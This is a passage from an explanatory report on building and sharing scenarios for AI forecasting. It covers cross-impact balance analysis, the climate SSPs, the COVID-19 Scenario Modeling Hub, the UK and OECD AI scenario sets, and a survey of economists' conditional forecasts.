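| Ample, strict, fast | ample: −2 + 1 = −1; tight: +2 − 1 = +1 | light: −1 + 2 = +1; strict: +1 − 2 = −1 | fast: +2 − 1 = +1; slow: −2 + 1 = −1 | Fails |

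In the scenario that passes, the chosen state has the higher sum for all three factors. The scenario that fails is a version of the two analysts' world, with strict limits and plentiful chips. It fails on chip supply because the limits outweigh the money from adopters, and on regulation because the adopters' lobbying outweighs governments' worries. Of the other six combinations, only the one with tight chips, strict regulation and slow adoption passes.

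Weimer-Jehle also measures how badly a scenario fails, using the largest gap between a chosen state's sum and the best alternative's sum. Here that gap is 2 points. On a larger matrix, an analyst might keep scenarios that fail by only a point or so, since few experts could defend the difference between a score of 1 and a score of 2.

### Morphological analysis and Bayesian networks

*Morphological analysis* uses the same factors and states, but the analyst rules out only combinations that contain a contradiction, usually between two states. In the example, an analyst might rule out any combination that pairs ample chips with strict regulation, or tight chips with fast adoption. Four of the eight combinations remain, twice as many as pass the cross-impact test. One of the extra combinations has tight chips, light regulation and slow adoption. No two of these states contradict each other, but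 the combination fails the cross-impact test when the influences are added up, because slow adoption leaves few businesses to lobby against strict rules.

No major set of scenarios for advanced AI appears to have used cross-impact balance analysis. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, used morphological analysis for *The future of AI* (2025), which describes five scenarios ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. According to CFG, the British government's AI scenarios for 2030 also used this method.

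CFG began with 25 factors, cut them to nine, and treated each as something that either happens or doesn't, which gives 512 combinations. Its team then discarded pairs and triplets of factors that they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they ruled out an escalating race between the United States and China without AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because they thought governments would not otherwise make AI a top security priority. The four rules CFG describes would leave 210 combinations. The team used their judgement to group the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, which they revised after feedback from 20 outside experts.

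Two features of this procedure matter when reusing the scenarios as context assumptions. First, it excludes some plausible worlds because they are less relevant. CFG said that worlds with powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and without large-scale misuse were not unlikely, but left them out because misuse matters more to policymakers. Second, striking out a combination treats it as impossible when it may only be unlikely. Governments might well start a race because they expect AI to speed up research, before it does. Scoring that combination −2 instead of striking it out would record CFG's doubt and still let other factors outweigh it.

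CFG also chose its nine factors to be as causally independent as possible, so that each would add variety. That would be the wrong choice for cross-impact balance analysis, because if no factor influenced any other, every score would be zero, every sum would tie, and all 512 combinations would pass. CFG set aside some factors as too far "upstream", including chip supply, a global economic crisis and a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan. Timelines models take factors like these as given.

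A *Bayesian network* goes further than either method by giving every combination a probability. It is a diagram of factors joined by arrows, with a table for each factor that lists the probability of its states given the states of the factors that point to it. These probabilities are hard to collect. Roponen and Salo, in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, reduce the work by asking experts for the probability of each state on its own and for multipliers that show how many times more likely one state becomes when another is known to occur. An optimisation procedure then finds the scenario probabilities that fit these answers as well as possible, even if the answers are slightly inconsistent. Roponen and Salo tried the method on the question of how 3D printing might affect the Finnish Defence Forces.

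In the AI example, suppose experts give ample chips a probability of 60% and strict regulation 30%, and think strict regulation would halve the chance of ample chips from 60% to 30%. The probability of both together is then 0.3 × 30%, or 9%. This awkward combination stays in the analysis, but with half the 18% probability it would have if the two were independent. The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, so an analyst who wants them to represent causes has to split mutual influences, such as the one between chips and adoption, into successive periods.

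### Context scenarios in German energy research

Three projects in ENERGY-TRANS, a German research alliance, built context scenarios with cross-impact balance analysis and used them as inputs to energy models. The largest dealt with the national energy transition. Its team of three specialists in the method and two energy modellers defined 39 factors and had help from 65 other researchers from 32 institutions. Thirty-nine factors form 1,482 directed pairs, and would have about 550 billion possible combinations even if each had only two states. The team ran two energy models with the resulting scenarios and compared energy demand, the share of renewables and carbon dioxide emissions.

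The other two projects were smaller. One modelled the energy demand of private households, using eight experts from the team's own institution and three linked matrices for the global, national and household levels. The other modelled regions of Germany with four experts. The team on this second project, all modellers, adopted the method after their work had begun, partly so that their sub-models would use the same population trends. They took one favourable national scenario from the household project and fitted a regional one to it.

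When members of the three projects compared their methods in 2021, the clearest difference was how they had handled disagreement between experts. The household and regional projects had their experts discuss each influence until they settled on one score. This produced a single matrix quickly, but the matrix did not show where the experts had disagreed. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, note that in group discussions a majority or a few dominant people can determine the consensus, and that groups rarely document dissenting views.

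The national project interviewed its experts separately, usually several for each factor. It then ran a *Delphi*-style written exchange, in which experts see each other's answers and can revise their own. Experts whose scores differed strongly from the rest received the opposing arguments and could change their scores. This usually narrowed the disagreement without ending it, and the team averaged the resulting scores. The team kept the separate scores and reasons on file so others could still examine the disagreements.

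Averaging experts' scores can distort the result. In the AI example, suppose half the experts expect adopters to lobby against regulation, as in the table. The other half expect fast adoption to provoke a public backlash, so they reverse the signs of all four scores that run from adoption to regulation. Two scenarios pass under the first group's scores, one with ample chips, light regulation and fast adoption, and one with the opposite of each. Both fail under the second group's scores, and the only scenario that passes has tight chips, light regulation and slow adoption, because of a tie in chip supply. Averaging sets the four scores to zero, which means adoption has no effect on regulation. Nobody on the panel believes that, yet the averaged matrix passes the same single scenario as the second group's, and the first group's two scenarios are lost. Running the matrix once for each group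 would avoid this, though it would produce more scenarios.

All three projects also had to turn words into numbers, because an energy model can't use "strong growth" as an input. The national and regional projects attached numbers to the states before experts scored them. This made it clear what the experts were scoring, but gave the modellers less freedom to adjust the values later. The household project added numbers just before the model runs, so its experts scored relative terms such as "high" and "low", which each of them may have understood differently.

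Some parts of the scenarios could not be carried over into the models. The national project had a factor for individual consumers' behaviour, but its energy model had only a figure for total consumption per head, so the factor could not affect the calculation directly. In the regional project, one of the models could not represent a shrinking economy, so the team had to drop every scenario that included one. The models also needed many inputs that no scenario mentioned, and modellers had to choose values they thought fitted each scenario.

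Assigning numbers to qualitative states can also create patterns that nobody intended. In Ross and Ross's scenario for Germany, policy remains at "medium" strictness until 2040 and becomes "high" in 2045. Each state has one set of values, so the carbon price stays flat for years and then jumps. AI forecasters would face all these problems. When CFG projected the largest training runs, it had to assign growth rates to its storylines. Its initial rates ranged from 2.5-fold a year where AI progress stalls to 3.5-fold where it takes off. Someone else could reasonably choose a much wider range for the same storylines.

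### Objections to the method

Critics point out that the scores are only judgements, and that a matrix of whole numbers makes them look more rigorous than they are. The reversal of four scores in the AI example shows how much can depend on them. Defenders usually reply that a group choosing scenarios by discussion also relies on judgements, but outsiders can't inspect them. With a matrix, anyone who disagrees about one influence can change its score and run the analysis again.

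Ross and Ross did this systematically. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play a panel of five experts who scored 15 factors for the German energy transition and said how confident they were in each score. They then ran the analysis 10,000 times, drawing scores at random around the panel's figures, and more widely where confidence was low. Scenarios that keep passing when the scores change do not depend on the exact numbers. But one model played all five experts, so their agreement is weak evidence that the scores are right. If the model scores an influence wrongly but with high confidence, that score will also hardly vary between runs.

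A more serious objection is that checking for consistency doesn't measure probability. Salo and colleagues examine the method for use in safety assessment, where analysts must not underestimate the total risk. In one published example, only 3 of 324 combinations pass the consistency check. Even if each of the other 321 had a probability of only 0.1%, together they would add up to about 32%. Salo and colleagues accept that analysts can deliberately add dangerous scenarios to the set, but argue that without probabilities nobody can tell whether they have added enough.

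This objection holds for risk estimates. The quantitative risk models of AI multiply hazards by time and need the probability of each path, so a probabilistic method suits them better. The objection matters less for conditional forecasts. A timelines modeller who wants to know what happens if chips are scarce and regulation is strict needs a coherent description of that world, and can leave its probability to someone else. Even there, Ross and Ross call passing the test necessary but not sufficient for a coherent story, because two states can each have the highest sum and still be hard to explain together.

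The filter may also discard futures that are surprising but possible, though in practice it often finds surprising ones too. When researchers applied it to scenarios that groups had composed by discussion, including earlier ones for climate research, they found self-consistent futures that the groups had missed. However, Salo and colleagues show that for some matrices, no scenario passes the filter.

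In the AI example, every combination fails if we double the influence of light regulation on chip supply in the matrix of the experts who expect a backlash. Ample chips bring fast adoption, fast adoption brings strict regulation, and strict regulation makes chips tight. Adoption then slows, regulation relaxes, and chips become ample again. Weimer-Jehle's procedure for finding passing scenarios, which repeatedly moves each failing factor to its highest-scoring state, would repeat this loop forever. If those experts were right, no fixed assumption about regulation would hold for long, and a forecaster should use a sequence of assumptions instead.

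*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) extends the method to handle surprises. Scenarios develop over several periods, and analysts can add a single large shock, switch to a different matrix, or make the scores more uncertain in later periods. Some runs then reach outcomes that the experts' central scores would hardly ever produce. Ross warns against reading the share of runs that reach an outcome as its probability, and describes the method as "structured expert judgement stepped through time" that nobody has validated against data.

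Ross also measures how far each period is from a self-consistent state, which matters a lot for AI. A government could pass strict limits on chips while companies still have large stocks of them and adoption is rising quickly. This combination failed in the worked example, and it might last only two or three years, until the chips aged or the law changed. An energy modeller looking at 2050 can ignore it, but someone forecasting an automated coder for 2028 can't, because the milestone could arrive before the factors settle. That forecaster should keep such a temporary world in the set and note how long it could last.

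## How the same scenarios are given to several models

To compare several models, someone has to give all the modellers the same coherent set of assumptions and decide how much of it they must use. *Harmonisation* strictly means giving every model the same values for the same context assumptions, but in practice the amount shared varies. Modellers can share only a story, a story plus numbers for a few main drivers, or a value for every input that their models have in common.

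### Degrees of harmonisation

Suppose two timelines modellers both receive the story "lenders pull back and compute growth slows". A milestone needs 10,000 times today's effective compute in model A and 1,000 times in model B. A's builder reads "slows" as tripling each year and gets the milestone in 8.4 years. B's builder reads it as doubling each year and gets 10 years. The results look fairly close, and the model with the lower compute requirement has the later date.

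If both builders use threefold growth, A still gives 8.4 years but B gives 6.3. If both use a doubling, the results are 13.3 and 10 years. With a shared growth figure, the models' results differ by more than they did at first, and in the opposite direction. The gap also depends on which figure they share (2.1 years for threefold growth, 3.3 for a doubling), so it is worth running at least two values.

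| What the models share | What becomes comparable | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Only the story | Broad conclusions, such as whether weak investment delays a milestone | How each modeller turned words into numbers |
| The story and a few main drivers | Results for the same investment, population or regulation | Differences in all the other inputs |
| Every common input | The effect of each model's structure | How unsure the modellers are about the inputs |

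Human experts can often work only from a story, such as the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios of AI progress that one survey gave to economists. Giving models all the same inputs shows how their structures affect the results, much as the swap test does, but it makes some builders run their models on values they think are wrong. It also narrows the spread of results, which a careless reader may mistake for confidence, and any error in the shared values affects every model.

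Full harmonisation also has a technical problem. Modellers fit parameters, such as the constant k in the time-horizon model, to particular data. If the shared scenario supplies a different measure of compute, such as total chip sales, the old value of k will make the forecast wrong even if the scenario is right. A modeller who adopts a shared input therefore usually has to refit some parameters.

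### The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

Climate researchers have the most experience with sharing a few main drivers across models. Their *Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (SSPs) are five accounts of how world society might develop over this century. *Achievements and needs for the climate change scenario framework* (O'Neill, Carter and colleagues, 2020) reviewed how researchers had used them.

The five stories were written first and cover population, education, inequality, governance and technology. They were chosen to differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a changed climate. Both are hard in SSP3, a world of rival nations, and easier in SSP1, a world that turns to sustainability.

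Researchers then turned part of each story into population, education, urbanisation and GDP figures for individual countries. They used the education figures to project both population and GDP, which helped keep the numbers consistent with each other.

Finally, teams ran *integrated assessment models*, which combine the economy, energy and land use, to calculate the emissions each society would produce. Some of these emission paths became inputs to models of the physical climate. For energy and land use, the modellers worked from longer versions of the stories, so they still had to interpret some of the words themselves.

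The table condenses a summary in *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (2025) by Fan, Wilson and colleagues, who added the last column themselves.

| Pathway | Economic growth | Population growth | Technological development | Digital change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, Sustainability | High; medium in rich countries | Fairly low | Rapid | Medium to high |
| SSP2, Middle of the Road | Medium, uneven | Medium | Medium, uneven | Medium to low |
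| SSP3, Regional Rivalry | Slow | High; low in rich countries | Slow | Low |
| SSP4, Inequality | Low in poor countries, medium elsewhere | Fairly high; low in rich countries | Rapid in high-tech economies, slow elsewhere | Medium to low |
| SSP5, Fossil-fuelled Development | High | Fairly low | Rapid | High |

The SSPs deliberately leave out climate policy and damage from climate change, so a researcher can add a carbon tax to SSP2, compare the result with plain SSP2, and attribute the difference to the tax. O'Neill and colleagues note that people outside research often find a world without climate policy unrealistic, and recommend extra reference scenarios that include current policies. An AI scenario with no new regulation has the same advantage and drawback.

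By 2020, more than 1,380 analyses had used the SSPs. Over 890 used the population figures and over 780 used GDP, but only about 580 used the stories. Two studies that both name SSP2 may therefore share little more than a population path, though that is enough for some purposes. In *Enhancing engagement between the population, environment, and climate research communities*, Hunter and O'Neill (2014) hoped that the pathways would give local case studies "a basic level of harmonization" so that researchers could generalise from them.

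Common scenarios also let researchers compare the effects of social change and climate change. One study in the 2020 review found that global exposure to climate risks across several sectors roughly doubles between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming. Among people vulnerable to poverty, exposure was 8 to 32 times greater in SSP3 than in SSP1. If each study assumed its own societies, it would be hard to tell whether a difference that large came from those assumptions or from the studies' methods.

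The review also lists shortcomings. Many studies combined a society with a level of warming it probably could not produce. For instance, several models had reached the highest standard warming path only in SSP5, and none of them could reach the two lowest in SSP3. Disruptive events, such as unexpectedly rapid progress in artificial intelligence, were under-represented. The population and GDP figures were also out of date, since they started from 2010.

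Updating a shared set is awkward because it is useful only while it stays the same. If half the researchers move to new figures, their results no longer match the other half's. O'Neill and colleagues suggest keeping the stories stable, updating the numbers at least every five years, and labelling each version clearly. Keeping the stories stable while updating the numbers would suit AI forecasting, but a five-year cycle would be too slow, since the AI Futures Project's inputs needed revision within three months.

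### Adding AI to the climate scenarios

In a 2024 commentary in the journal *One Earth*, Carlsen and colleagues discussed the absence of AI from the SSPs. According to a summary by the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), they argue that AI could affect every driver in the SSPs and is advancing fast enough to make today's scenarios obsolete.

The original stories barely mention digital technology, apart from one reference in SSP5, and Fan and colleagues tried to fill part of that gap. They looked at how a United Nations index of digital government, which combines internet access, skills and online services, changed in 62 countries between 2003 and 2020. GDP per head, spending on research and development, and population explained much of the pattern. The team then put each pathway's projections of those three quantities into the fitted equation to project digital change up to 2050. Depending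 on the pathway, between 5% and 45% of the people in those countries would live with relatively low levels of digital transformation in 2050.

This kind of extension leaves the original pathways untouched, so earlier studies remain comparable. But its equation lets economic growth affect digital change and not the reverse. If AI makes an economy grow much faster, the possibility that most interests AI forecasters, the GDP figures in all five pathways will be wrong and the extension cannot correct them. Fan and colleagues also warn that an equation fitted to past data may miss breakthroughs such as generative AI.

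A 2026 preprint, *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures*, instead models how AI affects energy and emissions. Researchers interviewed and surveyed experts about AI's effects up to 2040, then ran the answers through an integrated assessment model. Projected cumulative carbon dioxide emissions by 2040 ranged from 11% above a baseline without AI effects to 1.4% below it.

The supplement to *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* describes how the researchers turned four stories into numbers. For each of ten inputs, they took low, medium and high values from the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the experts' answers. Each story uses a particular mix of these values. AI's electricity use in 2040 equals 3.2% of all electricity used in 2024 at the low value and 26.9% at the high one. Both "AI Race" and "Climate-misaligned AI" use the high value, but AI cuts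 the cost of renewables by 40% in "AI Race" and by under 2% in "Climate-misaligned AI".

Other modellers could reuse these values directly, which is an advantage over a story alone. But so far the range of emissions comes from only one model, so it is unknown how much of the range depends on that model. The ten inputs include demand for goods and for transport, but not economic growth. Neither project has tested Carlsen and colleagues' larger point that AI could change all the basic drivers at once.

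The choice of which AI drivers to share also matters. A second preprint, *Digitalisation and AI impacts on energy transitions and climate targets*, finds that digital and AI applications in transport and buildings pose about five times the emission risk of data centres and other infrastructure. If modellers agreed only on the electricity use of data centres, their models could still differ in their assumptions about the larger source of risk.

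### The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

Epidemic modellers waited months to compare their scenarios with what happened, whereas climate modellers will wait decades to do so for their long-range scenarios. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, formed in December 2020, gave common scenarios to several teams and published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) scored those projections.

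In each round the hub's coordinators asked public health officials what they needed to know and drafted scenarios with the modelling teams. After the first round, every set had four scenarios in a two-by-two grid. One axis might be vaccine uptake (low or high), and the other how much faster a new variant spreads (a little or a lot). Between four and nine teams took part in each round. They all had to use the same values for the two axes, but each team built its own model, fitted it to the data and made its projections independently. The coordinators then averaged the teams' probabilities into one combined projection. From the fourth round on, they left the most extreme values out of the average.

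A projection of this kind can miss for two reasons. If y is the outcome, M(s) is what a model projects under scenario s, and s* is what the scenario's drivers really did, then

y − M(s) = [y − M(s*)] + [M(s*) − M(s)]

The first bracket is the model's error, which would remain even if the scenario had been exactly right. The second is the error from the scenario. Rerunning every model with the true vaccination and variant figures would measure both. Howerton and colleagues took an easier approach and scored the models only in weeks when a scenario had stayed close to reality, so that most of the remaining error should come from the models.

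Howerton and colleagues first judged the scenarios. An axis "brackets" reality if the true value falls between its low and high settings. They could check 19 of the 28 axes, and 14 of those bracketed reality. Vaccine uptake was harder to bracket than the properties of variants that scientists had already identified. The scenarios failed most often because of a variant that nobody had included. This happened in 7 of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The Omicron variant made one further round out of date before the hub could release it. From then on, the hub regularly used one axis for the possible arrival of a variant that escapes immunity, and its later scenarios held up.

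To score the models, Howerton and colleagues removed 79 of 400 projected weeks because an unexpected variant had become dominant. For each remaining week, they kept the one or two scenarios closest to what happened. They dropped weeks where they couldn't identify those scenarios, which left 292. A well-calibrated 95% interval contains the outcome 95% of the time.

| Outcome | Combined projection: outcomes inside the 95% interval | Median single model |
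|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% |

So even in weeks when the scenarios were roughly right, a typical team was badly overconfident. The combined projection was also overconfident, but much less so. It ranked first among all the models for 19 of the 42 combinations of round and outcome, and in the top three for 39. Some of the remaining error may come from the scenarios, because even the closest scenario was not necessarily correct.

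AI forecasters could copy the grid fairly directly, with fast and slow growth in computing investment on one axis and light and strict regulation on the other. The regulation axis will be hard to check in 2030 unless the scenario says what counts as strict, such as a legal cap on the size of training runs. Howerton and colleagues had the same problem in rounds 3 to 5. They could compare vaccination figures with records, but they could not assess any of the three axes that dealt with measures such as distancing rules.

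The practical side is easier to borrow. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes Hubverse, a shared set of software tools for collecting, combining and scoring the output of many teams. Its developers think the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which made predictions a few weeks ahead, could have started even earlier if the tools had existed in 2020.

### Two AI scenario sets from governments

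Two public bodies have published scenarios that others could use as common inputs. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers five scenarios as a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI across the British government. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) offers four as a baseline for analysing AI's development and effects.

| | Government Office for Science | OECD |
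|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement, global cooperation | Nine kinds of AI capability, from language and problem solving to robotics |
| Horizon | 2030, with a short outlook to 2040 | 2030 |
| Number of scenarios | Five | Four, each with two variants |
| Intended use | Testing and developing UK policy | Informing governments about the range of AI progress |
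| Probabilities | None | None |

Both sets of scenarios score their drivers from 1 to 5, so they look easy to match. The next table gives the scores for each British scenario and the OECD scenario closest to it in what AI can do.

| UK scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation | Nearest OECD scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Progress Slows |
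| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Progress Slows |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | Progress Continues |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Progress Continues |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Progress Accelerates |
| None | – | – | – | – | – | – | Progress Stalls |

The scenarios match best in the middle of the range, where AI in Progress Continues and both of its British counterparts completes digital tasks that would take a skilled person about a month. But the OECD set has no scores for jobs, adoption or cooperation, so it doesn't distinguish a world where people keep their jobs from one with recession-level unemployment. Economists who ran a model on Progress Continues would have to add their own assumptions about these factors, and might choose opposite ones.

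The OECD and British scenarios do not overlap at the low end of AI capability. In the OECD's Progress Stalls, AI stays near its 2025 level until 2030, completing software tasks of about four hours with a 50% success rate. In the British set, even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026. Timing partly explains the difference. The OECD's evidence ends in October 2025, while the Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that AI could complete software tasks of about 12 hours by February 2026. The OECD published its paper that month, so Progress Stalls was already out of date for software when it appeared.

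The OECD and British scores measure different things. An OECD score of 5 means roughly human-level performance in one ability, such as vision. On the British scale, 5 is the upper end of what seemed plausible for 2030, which for capability means outperforming experts at nearly everything. The British set has no separate score for robotics. Averaging the OECD's nine scores to get a British one would therefore produce a number with no clear meaning.

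The sets also treat policy differently. The British scenarios exclude responses by the UK government so that officials can test them, but they include many actions by other states, such as American control over access to the best systems in Take-Off. The OECD allows policy to cause its scenarios. For example, progress might stall because governments stop it, because investment collapses, or because the technology reaches its limits while investment stays high. Since investment could be high or low when progress stalls, a modeller can't get an investment figure from that scenario.

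In both sets, any two scenarios differ in several drivers at once, whereas the epidemic hub's grid has pairs that differ in only one. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, for example, have the same capability score but differ on the other five. If an economic model gives much higher unemployment in Transformation Economy, the analyst can't tell from those two runs whether concentration among AI companies, faster adoption or poor international cooperation was responsible. This hardly matters for the British set's purpose, which is to test whether a policy survives very different futures. Modellers who want to isolate causes would need to add intermediate scenarios that change one score at a time.

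Capability is the hardest driver to share because economic models can take it as an input, but a timelines model produces it as an output. If a scenario specifies that AI will outperform experts by 2029, a timelines model has little left to forecast. The British labour scores create a similar difficulty for economic models that calculate employment.

### When a model calculates what the scenario fixes

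Most timelines models take computing investment as an input, while *GATE* calculates it, so a shared scenario can conflict with GATE's own result. For example, a scenario might set world investment in AI at $1 trillion in a given year, far below the $25 trillion that GATE's planner chose for 2025.

An analyst could override GATE's planner by feeding an investment path directly into the separate module for AI development, which converts any such path into effective compute. But then extra output would no longer lead to extra investment, and that feedback is much of the reason for using GATE. Three other remedies preserve the feedback.

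To **calibrate to the baseline**, the analyst adjusts GATE's settings until its ordinary run gives $1 trillion of investment, then keeps those settings for every experiment. Investment matches the scenario at the start and can still respond when the analyst introduces a tax or a faster algorithm. Several settings could bring investment down, including the cost of expanding capacity quickly, investors' uncertainty, and how much they undervalue research.

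But different settings can give the same baseline and different responses. In a much simpler model than GATE, investing I trillion dollars might earn a total return of 10√I trillion dollars. A planner who maximises 10√I − I invests $25 trillion. To reduce this to $1 trillion, an analyst can assume either that investors capture only a fifth of the return or that investing costs five times as much. If a new policy then doubles the share of the return that investors capture, up to the whole of it, investment rises to $4 trillion under the first assumption but stays at $1 trillion under the second, where investors already captured the whole return. Anyone who calibrates a model should say which setting they changed and try at least one other.

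**The models can pass values back and forth.** The timelines model converts investment into the share of tasks that AI can perform, and the economic model converts that share into output and new investment. They repeat this until the numbers stop changing. For example, suppose AI performs 10% of tasks plus 5 percentage points for each $1 trillion invested, and investment is $1 trillion plus $0.1 trillion for each percentage point of tasks AI performs. Starting from $1 trillion, investment rises to $2.5 trillion, then $3.25 trillion, then about $3.63 trillion, and settles at $4 trillion, with AI performing 30% of tasks.

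This makes the two models consistent with each other, but the scenario's $1 trillion becomes only a starting guess, and every other model in the comparison now has to use $4 trillion instead. The exchange may also never converge. If investment rises by $0.25 trillion for each percentage point of tasks automated, the numbers grow each round until AI performs more than 100% of tasks. Some AI forecasters expect feedback this strong. Modellers can avoid the runaway growth by exchanging values one simulated year at a time, so that this year's automation affects next year's investment. This works for investors who react to recent results, but not for GATE's standard planner, who foresees the entire future and needs the full path of automation before choosing anything.

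The analyst can **leave investment free and report it**. GATE receives all the other shared values and calculates investment, and the analyst prints that figure beside the results so that readers can tell a run with $25 trillion of investment from one with $1 trillion. The results are less comparable, but a mismatch between the calculated figure and the scenario's investment shows that the scenario's investment is inconsistent with GATE's assumptions. Climate researchers learned which societies could produce which levels of warming in much the same way, by letting their models calculate emissions and seeing which targets could not be met.

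Leaving investment free is probably the most honest choice for a first comparison between GATE and a set of timelines models, because calibration would hide a gap as large as 25 to 1. Calibration makes more sense when the question is how a particular policy would change investment from a level that everyone accepts. Exchanging values between the models takes the most work and is worth doing mainly when each model contains something the other lacks. Whichever remedy the modellers choose, they should mark in the results table which rows use investment as an input and which give it as a calculated value.

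## What experts still disagree about when given the same AI scenario

Researchers can give an AI scenario to people as well as to models. If everyone assumes the same AI and understands the scenario the same way, their forecasts should differ only because they disagree about what that AI would do to the economy.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gave three scenarios of AI progress to 69 economists, 52 professionals from AI companies and AI policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Respondents gave a probability for each scenario. They also forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, both unconditionally, based on all their own beliefs about AI, and assuming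 each scenario came true.

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI professionals and ended up with 121 participants. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to responses from under-represented economists.

### The scenarios and the forecasts

The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI can perform it about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. The table shows three of the five strands; the other two are creative work and carrying out long projects.

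| Scenario | Software | Research | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI handles about half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | It writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems in a new way | They load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help |
| Moderate | AI handles almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | It helps laboratories make rapid improvements, for example to solar cells | They load a dishwasher in any US home as fast as most people |
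| Rapid | No human freelancer outperforms AI | It cuts years of research to months or days | They do the dishes in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. But a quarter of them put the slow scenario at 16.8% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more.

The next table gives each group's median forecasts. The first number in each cell is unconditional, and the second is conditional on rapid progress. Growth is the annual average over the five years up to the date, and *participation* is the share of adults who are working or looking for work, which was 62.6% in January 2025.

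| Group | Growth to 2030 (%) | Growth to 2050 (%) | Participation, 2030 (%) | Participation, 2050 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 / 3.3 | 2.5 / 3.5 | 61.0 / 59.1 | 58.3 / 55.0 |
| AI professionals | 2.5 / 3.7 | 3.0 / 5.3 | 61.1 / 60.0 | 60.0 / 54.0 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 / 3.7 | 2.5 / 4.0 | 62.0 / 59.0 | 58.2 / 54.6 |
| Public | 2.4 / 3.5 | 2.8 / 4.5 | 62.0 / 60.6 | 60.0 / 57.7 |

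The median economist, asked to suppose AI that outperforms people at most things, expected growth to be about one percentage point higher. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, summarises the economists' written explanations for their forecasts. They pointed out that electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres.

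Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million lost jobs to AI by 2050 in the rapid scenario. They compared the economists' forecasts for labor force participation under slow progress (59.2%) and rapid progress (55.0%). The difference of 4.2 points is about 11 million people at today's population, which they rounded down. By using the slow scenario as the baseline, they treat it as one where AI displaces hardly anyone.

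Economists who assumed the same AI progress by 2030 still made very different forecasts, which the overall medians don't show. In the rapid-progress scenario, about a quarter of them expected growth of at least 5% a year to 2030. That group's median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 46.6%, compared with 58.0% for the other economists.

### Splitting the variance

Karger and colleagues wanted to know how much of the spread in forecasts came from disagreement about AI and how much from disagreement about its effects. They measured spread by *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, because variance divides neatly into parts. If Y is an outcome such as growth and S is the scenario, the *law of total variance* is

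Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

where E means an average. The first term is the average variance inside the scenarios, and the second is the variance of the scenarios' own averages. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely. Growth is either 1% or 3% in one of them and either 5% or 7% in the other, with even odds in each case. The variance inside each scenario is 1. The scenario averages, 2% and 6%, each lie two points from the overall average of 4%, so the variance between scenarios is 4. The total is 5, and the choice of scenario accounts for 80% of it.

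Karger and colleagues applied the same law again to separate each person's uncertainty from the differences between people. They fitted a probability curve to each respondent's low, middle and high estimates. They had asked for low and high estimates only for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario, so they combined the slow and moderate scenarios and worked out that curve from the other two. The table shows their four-way split for the economists, as percentages of total variance.

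| Source of variance | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7 | 75.3 | 85.2 | 56.7 |
| Disagreement between people within a scenario | 16.1 | 19.4 | 11.6 | 39.7 |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario arrives | 4.9 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Disagreement about which scenario arrives | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

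Most of the variance comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty, which accounts for 83.6% of it in forecasts of growth to 2030. Nearly all of the disagreement between economists is about what would happen within the same AI scenario.

The other groups show the same pattern, and Karger and colleagues also found that the groups differed less from one another than members of the same group did. Disagreement matters most in forecasts of participation in 2050. Among the AI professionals, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 61.7% of the variance in that forecast, well above the share from their own uncertainty.

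### Why an unlikely scenario can hardly contribute

With only two scenarios, the variance between them has a simple formula:

p(1 − p) × d²

Here p is the average probability of the rapid scenario, and d is the gap between average growth in the rapid scenario and in the merged one. Economists gave p = 0.14 and a gap of about one point, so the variance due to the scenarios is 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12. The standard deviation of all their growth forecasts was 1.494 points, for a total variance of 2.23. The scenarios therefore account for about 5% of the total variance, matching the 4.9% and 0.3% in the table.

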